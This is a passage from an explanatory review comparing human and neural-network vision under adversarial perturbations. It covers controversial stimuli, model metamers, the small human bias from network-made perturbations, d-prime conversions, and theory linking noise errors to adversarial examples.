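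When both networks were trained only to assign labels, most of the resulting images meant nothing to people. One network still detected digits in these images, although its training had included pictures of other things. The images that did mean something to people usually involved the ℓ2-trained robust network. Its images showed traces of digits, and people tended to read the digit that this network detected.

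A generative classifier predicted people's ratings best. It learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. When Golan and colleagues searched for images that this classifier and an ordinary network labeled differently, the search almost always produced a digit that people could read, and they read it as the generative classifier did. The classifier's advantage in predicting ratings remained when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

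The second experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs, seven classifiers and 60 people. A hybrid network, trained both to label pictures and to estimate how likely each picture is, predicted people's ratings best overall. The two robust networks came next, and on the controversial images alone they did not differ significantly from the hybrid. In both experiments, other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any classifier did.

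These rankings depend on the mix of images, about seven in eight of which were controversial. On ordinary digits alone, the generative classifier predicted people's ratings less well than the ordinary networks. The experiments therefore show which classifiers match people's judgments most closely on images unlike their training data, and a different classifier may better model how people read normal handwriting.

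### Images that stay close to natural ones

Reznik and colleagues, including Golan, wanted to test robust networks without unrecognisable images. When the earlier study generated images to make robust networks disagree with each other, people often could not recognise the results. Like a fooling image, such a picture reveals a mismatch between networks and people, but it shows little about where a network places the boundary between two kinds of object. Training teaches a classifier to tell lions from ships, but it doesn't teach it to tell either from meaningless patterns.

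They therefore searched among the outputs of BigGAN, a generator network that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. In their search, 128 numbers controlled the details of the picture and two more set the mixture of the two target classes, for example lion and container ship. An evolutionary program tried 22 lists at a time, for up to 500 rounds, and favoured lists that lowered

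−log P_A(lion | x) − log P_B(ship | x).

This quantity approaches zero only when network A assigns a probability near one to "lion" and network B assigns a probability near one to "ship". The program does not need gradients, so misleading gradients cannot prevent the search from finding a network's errors.

The team used four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two based on self-attention, all trained at ε = 4. The networks form six pairs, and eight classes give 56 ways to assign a different target to each network in a pair. The team kept the three most controversial images for each assignment in each pair, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. All contained object-like forms, although some were hard to describe.

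Sixty people then judged 168 images each, so that every image received ten answers. Participants had no time limit. They chose between the two target labels and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the labels came from competing networks.

Each network matched people's choices about half the time on the images made to target it. The rates were 51.3% and 50.8% for the two convolutional networks and 49.3% and 48.6% for the two self-attention networks. People largely agreed with one another about what the images showed, since a participant's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the image 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

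### Why the four scores average 50%

Those four scores had to average about 50%, whatever people answered, so they are not four separate findings that a robust network does no better than chance. On every image, one of the two targeted networks classified the image as "lion" and the other as "ship", and the participant had to pick one of those labels. Each answer therefore matched exactly one of the two networks, so the four networks together matched half the time. Differences in how many of each network's images a participant saw could shift the average slightly, but the four published scores average exactly 50.0%.

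The individual scores could still have differed widely. Reznik and colleagues simulated people who draw their category boundaries where one of the networks does, with realistic variation between individuals. That network matched the simulated people on 85.5 to 87.9% of trials, and the other three averaged about 38%. Real people's choices were split much more evenly. In the most uneven of the six pairings, they matched one network 57.9% of the time and the other 42.1%, a difference that was not significant after correction for testing six pairs.

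So none of the four networks is an accurate model of how people classify these images, and none is clearly better than the others. The scores do not show how much the networks differ from people on images in general. Two networks could each agree with people on 99% of the generator's pictures but err on different ones. A search for images on which the networks disagree would return only those errors, and each network would again match people about half the time. If researchers could search for images that two people classify differently, those two would also average 50% agreement with a third person.

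The fixed average also limits what can be learned from subsets of the data. On images that all ten participants classified the same way, the networks matched people 45.3 to 54.5% of the time. On answers marked "certain", the range was 48.0 to 52.6%. Reznik and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the mismatch persists when people are sure of what they see. No network did much better than the others on the clearest images, but the average of the four had to stay near 50% there too.

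One of their measures avoids this problem by including the network's confidence. It runs from −1 to 1, and a network scores above zero if it tends to be more confident in its label on the images where people agree with it. Both convolutional networks scored significantly above zero, at 0.10 and 0.15, while the self-attention networks did not. This agreement is weak, but it appeared even on images made to expose these networks' errors.

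### Networks that the search did not target

Networks that had no part in making the images give a fairer estimate of how much robust networks and people agree. Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on images made for the other three, and also tested 17 robust networks from a public ranking.

| Comparison | Agreement with a participant's choices |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images made to target it | 48.6 to 51.3% |
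| Each of the four networks, on images made for the other three | 64.6 to 72.0% |
| The 17 additional networks, on all images | 60.7 to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Another participant, on the same images | 81.3% on average |

The design does not fix an average for the last three rows. Another participant agreed 31.3 points more often than chance, and the additional networks agreed 17.3 points more often. By this measure, the networks captured a little over half of the agreement between people. The 14-point gap between networks and people has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0.

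The gap may be smaller on other images. The search selected images on which at least one robust network disagrees with people, and the 17 networks probably share some of that network's errors because they learned from the same kind of photographs. The search did not select for disagreement between people. The experiment included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to human judgement.

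Pairs of the additional networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people. Much of the networks' disagreement with people therefore seems to be specific to each network. If the networks shared a way of processing images that differed from the human way, they should have agreed with each other more.

More robust networks did not agree more closely with people either. Across the 17 networks, the correlations of size, ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy with agreement ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With so few networks, though, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship.

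### Images that a network treats as the same

A network can also differ from people by ignoring changes that matter to them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested for this with model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). Metamers are physically different inputs that a system processes as the same. For people, two different mixtures of light that look the same colour are metamers.

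To make a model metamer, the team recorded a network's internal activity at one stage while it processed a natural image. They started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the resulting image produced almost the same activity at that stage. All later stages depend only on that activity, so the network gave the new image the same label. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should recognise the same object in both images.

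Participants, choosing among 16 categories, could usually recognise metamers from a network's early stages, which closely resembled the original image. For metamers from late stages, their accuracy fell almost to chance in all ten ordinary networks tested, and many of the images looked like noise. At the time, four of the first five networks ranked among the top 11 on a benchmark for predicting neural responses in visual cortex. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results, so neither labels nor a preference for texture can explain the failure. The team found the same pattern in networks that recognise speech.

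Adversarial training made late-stage metamers much easier to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. The robust networks' metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Forced-choice accuracy also overstates how recognisable they were, since people can score above chance on a badly distorted picture.

Among 25 robust networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers far more often than the second's.

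A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers, and it can have recognisable metamers without being robust. For a photograph of a dog, a network is robust if it gives the label "dog" to every image that people cannot distinguish from the photograph. The network's metamers are the images it cannot distinguish from the photograph, and they are recognisable if they all still look like a dog to people. Robustness rules out changes that affect only the network, while recognisable metamers rule out changes that affect only people.

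Metamers from ordinary networks were usually as unrecognisable to other networks as to people, while those from robust networks were easier for both to recognise. A network therefore often ignores differences that other networks do not, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. This fits the low agreement between networks in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues.

People might have such peculiarities too. Feather and colleagues doubt it, because changes in training and design reduced them in networks, which means a recognition system need not have them. But human vision may not have evolved to avoid them. The team had no way to search for an individual's metamers. *MAME*, a later method that explores metamers with feedback from human observers, may offer a way to do so.

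### Large changes that leave the label intact

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced a similar mismatch by reversing the usual attack. His program changed CIFAR-10 pictures by at least a set amount while keeping the network's labels correct. Five people tried to name the clean and changed pictures, and could answer "cannot tell". They correctly named 85% of the clean pictures but only 8% of those with an ℓ2 change of 16, which is about 74 units per pixel value on a 0–255 scale if spread evenly. The network labelled all of these changed pictures correctly, with almost complete confidence.

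Random noise of the same size reduced people's accuracy to 5%, so their failure to recognise such damaged pictures is unsurprising. The mismatch is that the network was certain of its answers. The study is only a pilot, with 12 judgements at the highest strength, but a gap this large between people and the network is unlikely to be due to chance.

The attack worked just as well on an adversarially trained network. This is expected, because adversarial training penalises a network for changing its label too easily but not for keeping it too long. Borji's participants saw only pictures made with an ordinary network, so the pilot does not show how recognisable pictures made with the robust network would be.

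### How sensitivity can match when boundaries differ

Perturbations made with robust networks reliably steer people towards a target class, yet robust networks and people disagree about many controversial stimuli. A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose a person and a network judge animals by the same two features, snout and ears, each scored as positive when it looks like a dog's and negative when it looks like a cat's. They give the features different weights:

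person's score = 2 × snout + ears, network's score = snout + 2 × ears,

and each answers "dog" when the score is above zero.

An attack on the network changes the ears twice as much as the snout. A change of size 1 in that direction raises the network's score by √5, about 2.24, and the person's by 4/√5, about 1.79, which is 80% as much. If the image starts as a clear cat, with both features at −1, the network switches to "dog" after a change of 1.34 and the person after 1.68. A perturbation a little stronger than the one that fools the network would therefore fool both.

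An animal with a dog's snout (+1) and a cat's ears (−1) scores +1 for the person and −1 for the network, so they disagree. If animals varied equally in all directions, the two would disagree on about a fifth of them. A steering attack changes an image until it is well inside the region where both answer "dog", while a search for controversial images targets the region where they differ. Success at steering shows that the two scores tend to rise together, but not where each one crosses zero.

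Two systems that weigh features identically can still have different boundaries between categories, because one may need more evidence before it switches. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) measured such switching points in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*. They used an image generator to make 300 pictures that ranged in five steps from more like a duck to more like a rabbit. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose one of the two animals. The team determined the answers of eight ImageNet networks from the probabilities the networks gave to ducks and rabbits.

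People and networks both answered "rabbit" more often as the share of rabbit in the mixture rose. But at every generator setting, every network switched from "duck" to "rabbit" at a lower share (36 to 46%) than people did (47 to 49%). Most people would therefore call a picture with a 45% share of rabbit a duck, while most of the networks would call it a rabbit. The networks also appeared to switch more abruptly, but that comparison is less reliable because many of the published slopes lie outside their own confidence intervals.

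The shift towards "rabbit" may come from ImageNet's choice of classes. Its three rabbit and hare classes cover most rabbits, but it has no general class for ducks, so Hu and colleagues had to use "drake" and "red-breasted merganser". A network might give a generic duck a low score because it is neither of those. In a second experiment, with elephants and rabbits, most of the networks again leaned towards "rabbit", but less strongly, and AlexNet leaned towards "elephant". None of the eight was a robust network, so the study illustrates how boundaries can differ but does not measure how adversarial training affects them.

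Adversarial training offers little guidance about where the boundary between two classes should lie, as both Golan and colleagues and Reznik and colleagues stress. At ε = 4, it trains a network to keep the label "lion" for every image whose pixel values each differ by at most 4 units from those of a lion photograph. Changing every value by 4 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6, compared with about 130 between typical photographs in the experiments of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. The requirement therefore covers about 5% of the distance at each end between a lion and a ship. A network could meet it and still place the boundary almost anywhere in the remaining 90%, where most controversial stimuli are likely to be.

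## How large the human effect is, and what could explain its size

At ε = 2, people chose the picture that matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, while a network outside the attacked ensemble did so on 85.3%. This is the most direct comparison available, because people and the network faced the same kind of two-way choice. Other experiments produced much larger human effects, but with different images and tasks. The table lists the main behavioural results.

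| Experiment | Images and budget | Viewing time | Chance | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, correct answer available | Perturbed photographs, ε = 32 | 63 or 71 ms, then masks | 50% | Errors 4 to 9 points above the flipped control | Errors 72 to 89 points above the flipped control |
| Elsayed and colleagues, no correct answer | Perturbed photographs, ε = 40 | 63 or 71 ms, then masks | 50% | Target chosen significantly more than half the time | Target label in 57 to 89% of cases |
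| Veerabadran and colleagues, cats and dogs | Perturbed photographs, ε = 32 | No limit | 50% | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with the flipped control | – |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiment 4 | Pairs of perturbed photographs, ε = 2 | No limit | 50% | 52% matched the perturbation | 85.3% matched the perturbation |
| Zhou and Firestone, Experiment 1 | Evolved patterns, no budget | No limit | 50% | 74.2% chose the network's label | 100% by design |
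| Zhou and Firestone, Experiment 3a | Evolved patterns, no budget | No limit | 2.1% | 10.1% chose the network's label | 100% by design |
| Dujmović and colleagues, random labels | Evolved patterns, no budget | No stated limit | 25% | 49.8% chose the network's label | 100% by design |
| Dujmović and colleagues, rival labels | Evolved patterns, no budget | No stated limit | 25% | 28.5% chose the network's label | 100% by design |
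| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | Photographs perturbed with a robust network, ℓ2 budget of 30 | 200 ms | 11% | 60% chose the target | A second robust network made as many errors at about half the budget |
| Reznik and colleagues | Generated pictures on which robust networks disagree, no budget | No limit | 50% | 81.3% agreement with another person | 67.3% agreement with a person |

Most of these rows can't be compared with one another. In the experiments on fooling images, the network scores 100% because the researchers already knew its label when they chose the images. These images also contain no real object that competes with the network's label (a golden blob labelled "bagel", for example), so the 74.2% doesn't show a stronger form of the effect behind the 52%. In the experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, the original animal was visible and among the options, so chance is the wrong baseline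 for the 60%. Reznik and colleagues measured agreement about what unperturbed pictures show. The table omits the experiments by Golan and colleagues because they used ratings, which have no chance level.

### Converting the scores to d-prime

Psychologists use d-prime (d′) to measure how well someone can tell two things apart. Suppose a picture gives the viewer an impression of how cat-like it is, and this impression varies randomly from one viewing to the next. Then d′ is the distance between the average impressions of two pictures, measured in standard deviations of that variation. If the viewer compares the two pictures and picks the more cat-like one,

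d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(share of choices that match the perturbation),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The √2 allows for random variation in both impressions.

At ε = 2, people's 52% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07 and the network's 85.3% to a d′ of about 1.48, roughly 21 times as large. This ratio is imprecise because the human effect is so small. The test statistic that Veerabadran and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of about 50.9 to 53.1% for the human figure, or a d′ of 0.03 to 0.11.

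A low d′ can reflect a weak signal, a noisy observer, or both, so part of the gap may come from noise in individual human answers. A network always gives the same answer for the same pair, but a person may not. If every pair produced the same 52% bias, a majority vote of nearly 700 people would average out much of this noise and match the perturbation on about 85% of pairs.

For a task with one picture and two possible classes, d′ = 2 · Φ⁻¹(share correct), provided errors fall evenly on both classes. When people sorted cats and dogs without a time limit, d′ was 2.69 with the flipped perturbations and 2.21 with the adversarial ones, a fall of about 0.5. In the original flash experiment, the same kind of attack lowered the d′ of the two held-out networks by 5.7 and 6.4 on cats and dogs, about 12 times the human effect, though hidden features may account for some of the human errors.

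The conversion also helps with the fooling images. With m labels to choose from, the share of correct answers is

∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx,

where φ is the normal density. This is the probability that the network's label makes a stronger impression than all m − 1 alternatives, if the impressions vary independently. For Zhou and Firestone's evolved patterns, 74.2% with two labels gives a d′ of 0.92 and 10.1% with 48 labels gives 0.82. The 49.8% that Dujmović and colleagues found with four labels gives 0.83. These three scores look very different, but nearly all of the difference comes from the number of options.

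The result still depends heavily on which labels people can choose from. When the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, d′ was 0.42, compared with 0.13 for the rival labels chosen by the Bristol group. In these tasks, d′ measures how much better the network's label fits than the alternatives, so no single value describes how much people and the network agree about an image.

### Inattention

Someone who presses a key without looking will match the perturbation half the time, which pulls the average towards 50%. To explain the whole gap this way, attentive people would have to be as biased as the network. If a is the share of trials on which people paid attention, then

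0.5 + a × (0.853 − 0.5) = 0.52,

which gives a ≈ 0.06. People would have to have been attending on only about 6% of trials.

The catch trials make it very unlikely that participants attended to only 6% of trials and guessed on the rest. Experiment 4 kept only participants who made at most one mistake on eight questions with obvious answers, and someone guessing that often would pass about one time in twenty. A careless participant could still notice the obvious questions and click through the others, so the catch trials don't rule out inattention altogether. But even if people had guessed on half the non-catch trials, the bias on the trials they attended to would be only four percentage points. Veerabadran and colleagues reasonably call inattention a minor factor.

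### What people know and what a task lets them show

A person and a machine can respond differently to an image even if they see it the same way, for example because the person wasn't paying attention. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics to such cases. Competence is the knowledge a system has, and performance is what the system does with it in a particular situation. English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" know the past tense of "swim" but have made a slip. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they expected it to fall.

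Removing such obstacles can also confirm that a difference is real. Researchers wondered whether chimpanzees might fail to speak only because of their vocal tracts, so they taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but did not master the grammar. Firestone argues that this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

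He proposes three ways to compare people and machines more fairly: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, and fit the task to each. Research on adversarial images has used all three. The blurring layer in the flash experiment gave networks some of the limits of the human eye. Zhou and Firestone gave people a network's limits by making them choose from a fixed list of labels. The paired experiments fitted the task to people, who would otherwise have named the visible object without showing whether the perturbation affected them.

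People's apparent immunity to small perturbations was therefore partly a matter of performance, since a better task revealed a bias that didn't show when people named the object. But the gap between a d′ of 0.07 and one of 1.48 was measured with that better task, so any explanation based on performance has to identify an obstacle that remained in the paired experiments.

### Eyesight

The eye could be one such obstacle. A network receives the exact pixel values, while a person sees the image on a screen, through an eye with limited resolution and contrast sensitivity. Zhou and Firestone suggest that this may be why people cannot make out the faintest perturbations. If so, we can learn little from this failure about how people recognise objects, because the pattern may never reach the parts of the brain that do so.

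Dujmović and colleagues give two reasons why eyesight can't be the main explanation for the disagreement between people and networks. First, the same algorithm produced some fooling images on which people agreed with the network and others on which they did not. They see no reason to think networks use invisible details only in the images people cannot interpret. Second, many attacks change things anyone can see, such as an object's colour or pose. In their view, these attacks show that networks often rely on features "that humans can see but ignore".

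Both replies are convincing when the pattern is visible, but neither applies at ε = 2, where the pattern is faint by design. The eye may well filter out much of it, but not all, because people's choices still shifted.

The flash experiment is a better test of how much eyesight matters. Participants could see the perturbations, and the blurring layer steered the attack away from detail that the eye would miss. People still made far fewer extra errors than the left-out networks, so poor eyesight cannot explain most of that gap. The human bias was also small in the paired experiments, averaging about seven points at ε = 4 to 16, although many people would probably have noticed something at ε = 16.

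Researchers could measure how much eyesight contributes at ε = 2 by passing the pairs through a model of the screen and the eye before giving them to the network. If the network's 85.3% fell close to 52%, limited eyesight would explain most of the difference. If it stayed high, the cause would have to be later in visual processing.

### Feedback in the brain

The convolutional networks in the flash experiment pass signals in only one direction. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, and neurons within an area also influence each other. The brain could therefore revise a first impression of "dog" as later areas send signals back and it re-examines details such as whiskers.

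Elsayed and colleagues believed that their perturbations fooled people only under time pressure, and offered two interpretations. People with more time might be fundamentally more robust because feedback corrects the early mistake, in which case engineers should copy that feedback. Or people might remain highly vulnerable even with unlimited time, but to different perturbations, because an attack on a one-way network does not carry over to a system with feedback.

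Both interpretations assume that the effect disappears with longer viewing, but the later experiments weaken that assumption. People with no time limit still showed a bias at ε = 2 and still made extra errors on the adversarial cats and dogs. Feedback may reduce the influence, but it evidently does not remove it completely.

The results with brief exposures also count against feedback as the main explanation. At 63 milliseconds, with masks to cut processing short, the perturbations added only 4 to 9 percentage points to people's error rate. If feedback were the main protection, people should have been nearly as vulnerable as networks when it had so little time to act. The masks may not have blocked feedback completely, and fast local feedback could act within that time, but most of the protection was already in place after a very short look.

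Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which feedback connections within or between layers made networks more robust. This suggests that feedback is one way to gain robustness, but it doesn't show that human robustness comes from feedback. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also warn against mistaking a sufficient mechanism for a necessary one. Their case study of visual reasoning found that feedback may be unnecessary for tasks that earlier researchers had thought required it.

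### Training data and goals

ImageNet networks learn from still photographs that people chose and labelled, whereas a person learns to see by moving through a three-dimensional world. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the networks therefore learn a poorer version of the statistics of natural images. They also point out that the networks learn only to classify, while people use vision for many purposes, and that the networks represent depth and separate objects only implicitly, if at all. They cite studies in which networks became more robust when they were trained on more data, trained on several tasks at once, or given explicit representations of depth or objects.

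With richer training, networks have since matched people on some kinds of damaged pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 networks, many of them trained on vast collections of web pictures. It introduced six distortions that were unlikely to occur in those collections, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. In a laboratory, 19 people saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, for a total of 11,400 trials.

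The best networks matched or outperformed the best participants on most of the distortions. They did far better when shapes or stickers covered the object. People beat every network on the strongest version of a distortion that cut the picture into bent vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had done much better than networks on similar tests.

The networks' errors did not become more like people's, however. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, which is 1 if two observers fail on the same pictures and 0 if their errors coincide as often as chance predicts. Two independent observers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures. If their consistency is 0.4 instead, this happens on about 81% of pictures. Consistency between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. Li and colleagues conclude that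 the best networks have become more accurate by using strategies that differ from people's.

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* also reports that recent networks matched or exceeded human accuracy, but its other finding is more favourable: they fitted the overall pattern of human responses better than convolutional networks did. Both findings can hold, because a network may make more errors on the same kinds of image as people do and still fail on different individual images.

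These distortions were not adversarial attacks, and a model that handles them well may still be vulnerable to one. In 2026, an attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded on GPT-6 Astra more than half the time, without access to the model's weights. The task differed too much from the paired experiments for a direct comparison, but the result shows that a system trained far more broadly than an ImageNet network still has this weakness.

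Training the attacked networks on broader data has not clearly increased the effect on people. The ensembles that Veerabadran and colleagues pretrained on a large Google image collection affected people less than their main ensemble did, but they also contained fewer networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

Differences in training remain a plausible explanation for much of the gap, but this is hard to test because no network has been trained on everything a person experiences growing up. These differences also limit what we can conclude from the gap about networks in general. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* cites Firestone's example of a network that relies on texture because doing so works well on its training pictures. It would be unfair to conclude from this that all networks must process images differently from people.

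### The access problem

Without access to a person's gradient, an attacker would have to estimate the effect of each pixel value from the person's answers. Detecting a bias of 52% rather than 50% takes about 4,900 answers, so testing each of 196,608 pixel values separately would take about 960 million answers, or 61 years of answering every two seconds without a break. Even that would be too few, because changing a single value would shift the answers by far less than two percentage points. More efficient methods exist, but all of them need many answers from the system under attack.

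The 52% therefore comes from perturbations tailored to networks, and perturbations tailored to human vision might have a much larger effect within the same ε. The monkey recordings support this, because the attack on the neurons grew stronger as Guo and colleagues refitted the model that stood in for them. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also obtained their large effects by changing the network used for the attack, though their perturbations were much larger than ε = 2 allows.

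But the perturbations were not made using the network that scored 85.3% either; they transferred to it from other networks. Lack of access alone therefore cannot explain why it was so much more sensitive than people. It was presumably more similar to the attacked networks than a person is, having been trained on similar pictures for the same task of choosing a label. If so, how much the lack of access matters depends on how well the attacked networks approximate human vision.

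Researchers could find out how much better an attack on people could be by fitting a network to people's choices between perturbed pictures, computing new perturbations on it, testing those on the same people, and repeating the process. If the bias at ε = 2 rose well above 52%, the present figure would mostly reflect the use of networks that are poor models of human vision. If the bias stayed near 52% after many rounds, that would be evidence that human vision has few weaknesses of this kind, although a better attack could always overturn that conclusion.

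### Errors under noise imply errors nearby

There is also a mathematical reason to expect that adversarial images exist for people. Classifiers make some mistakes when random noise covers a picture. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that such mistakes imply the existence of other misclassified images much closer to the original picture.

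Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and that it lies at a distance d from a clean picture. Now add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary brings the picture closer to it. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The share μ of noisy copies that cross the boundary is therefore Φ(−d/σ), which gives

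d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If 1% of noisy copies of an image cause an error, the nearest error is 2.33σ from the original. A typical noisy copy is much further away, because the noise in all n pixel values adds up to a distance of σ√n. With n = 196,608, that is about 443σ, or about 190 times as far as the nearest error. Random noise rarely causes an error because almost none of it points towards the nearest one.

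Ford and colleagues found that the flat-boundary formula predicted the distance to the nearest known error quite well for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In one example, a network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. A typical copy was at a distance of 31.4 from the original, and the formula predicted a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at 0.024, so the formula's prediction can be far from the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

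They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of noisy copies causes errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as any shape can. People also misread noisy pictures, so Veerabadran and colleagues think adversarial images may be inevitable for people too.

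However, the theorem covers only distances from the noisy copies to the nearest error, not distances from the clean picture. An observer could make mistakes only when there is too much noise, failing on the noisiest 1% of copies. All the errors would then lie outside a sphere around the clean picture with a radius of about 445σ. Most noisy copies would be close to an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture would not. To conclude that the clean picture is also close to an error, the boundary between correct and wrong answers must be roughly flat. Ford and colleagues checked this for networks, but nobody has checked it for people.

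Human errors also may not fit the argument, which applies to a classifier that gets a fixed set of images wrong. In the study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, people misclassified photographs with random noise only slightly more often than clean ones. Many of those mistakes may have been lapses that would not recur if the same person saw the same picture again, so they would not belong to a fixed set.

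Even if people do have errors close to ordinary photographs, the argument about noise predicts only the distance to those errors, not their direction or which wrong answer they produce. In a space with 196,608 dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. A perturbation along one typically moves the picture only about 1/443 as far along the other, and is as likely to move it backwards as forwards. If the weaknesses of people and networks were unrelated, perturbations computed on networks would therefore leave human choices at 50% on average. The consistent bias towards the intended target requires some overlap between these weaknesses, which the argument about noise does not predict.
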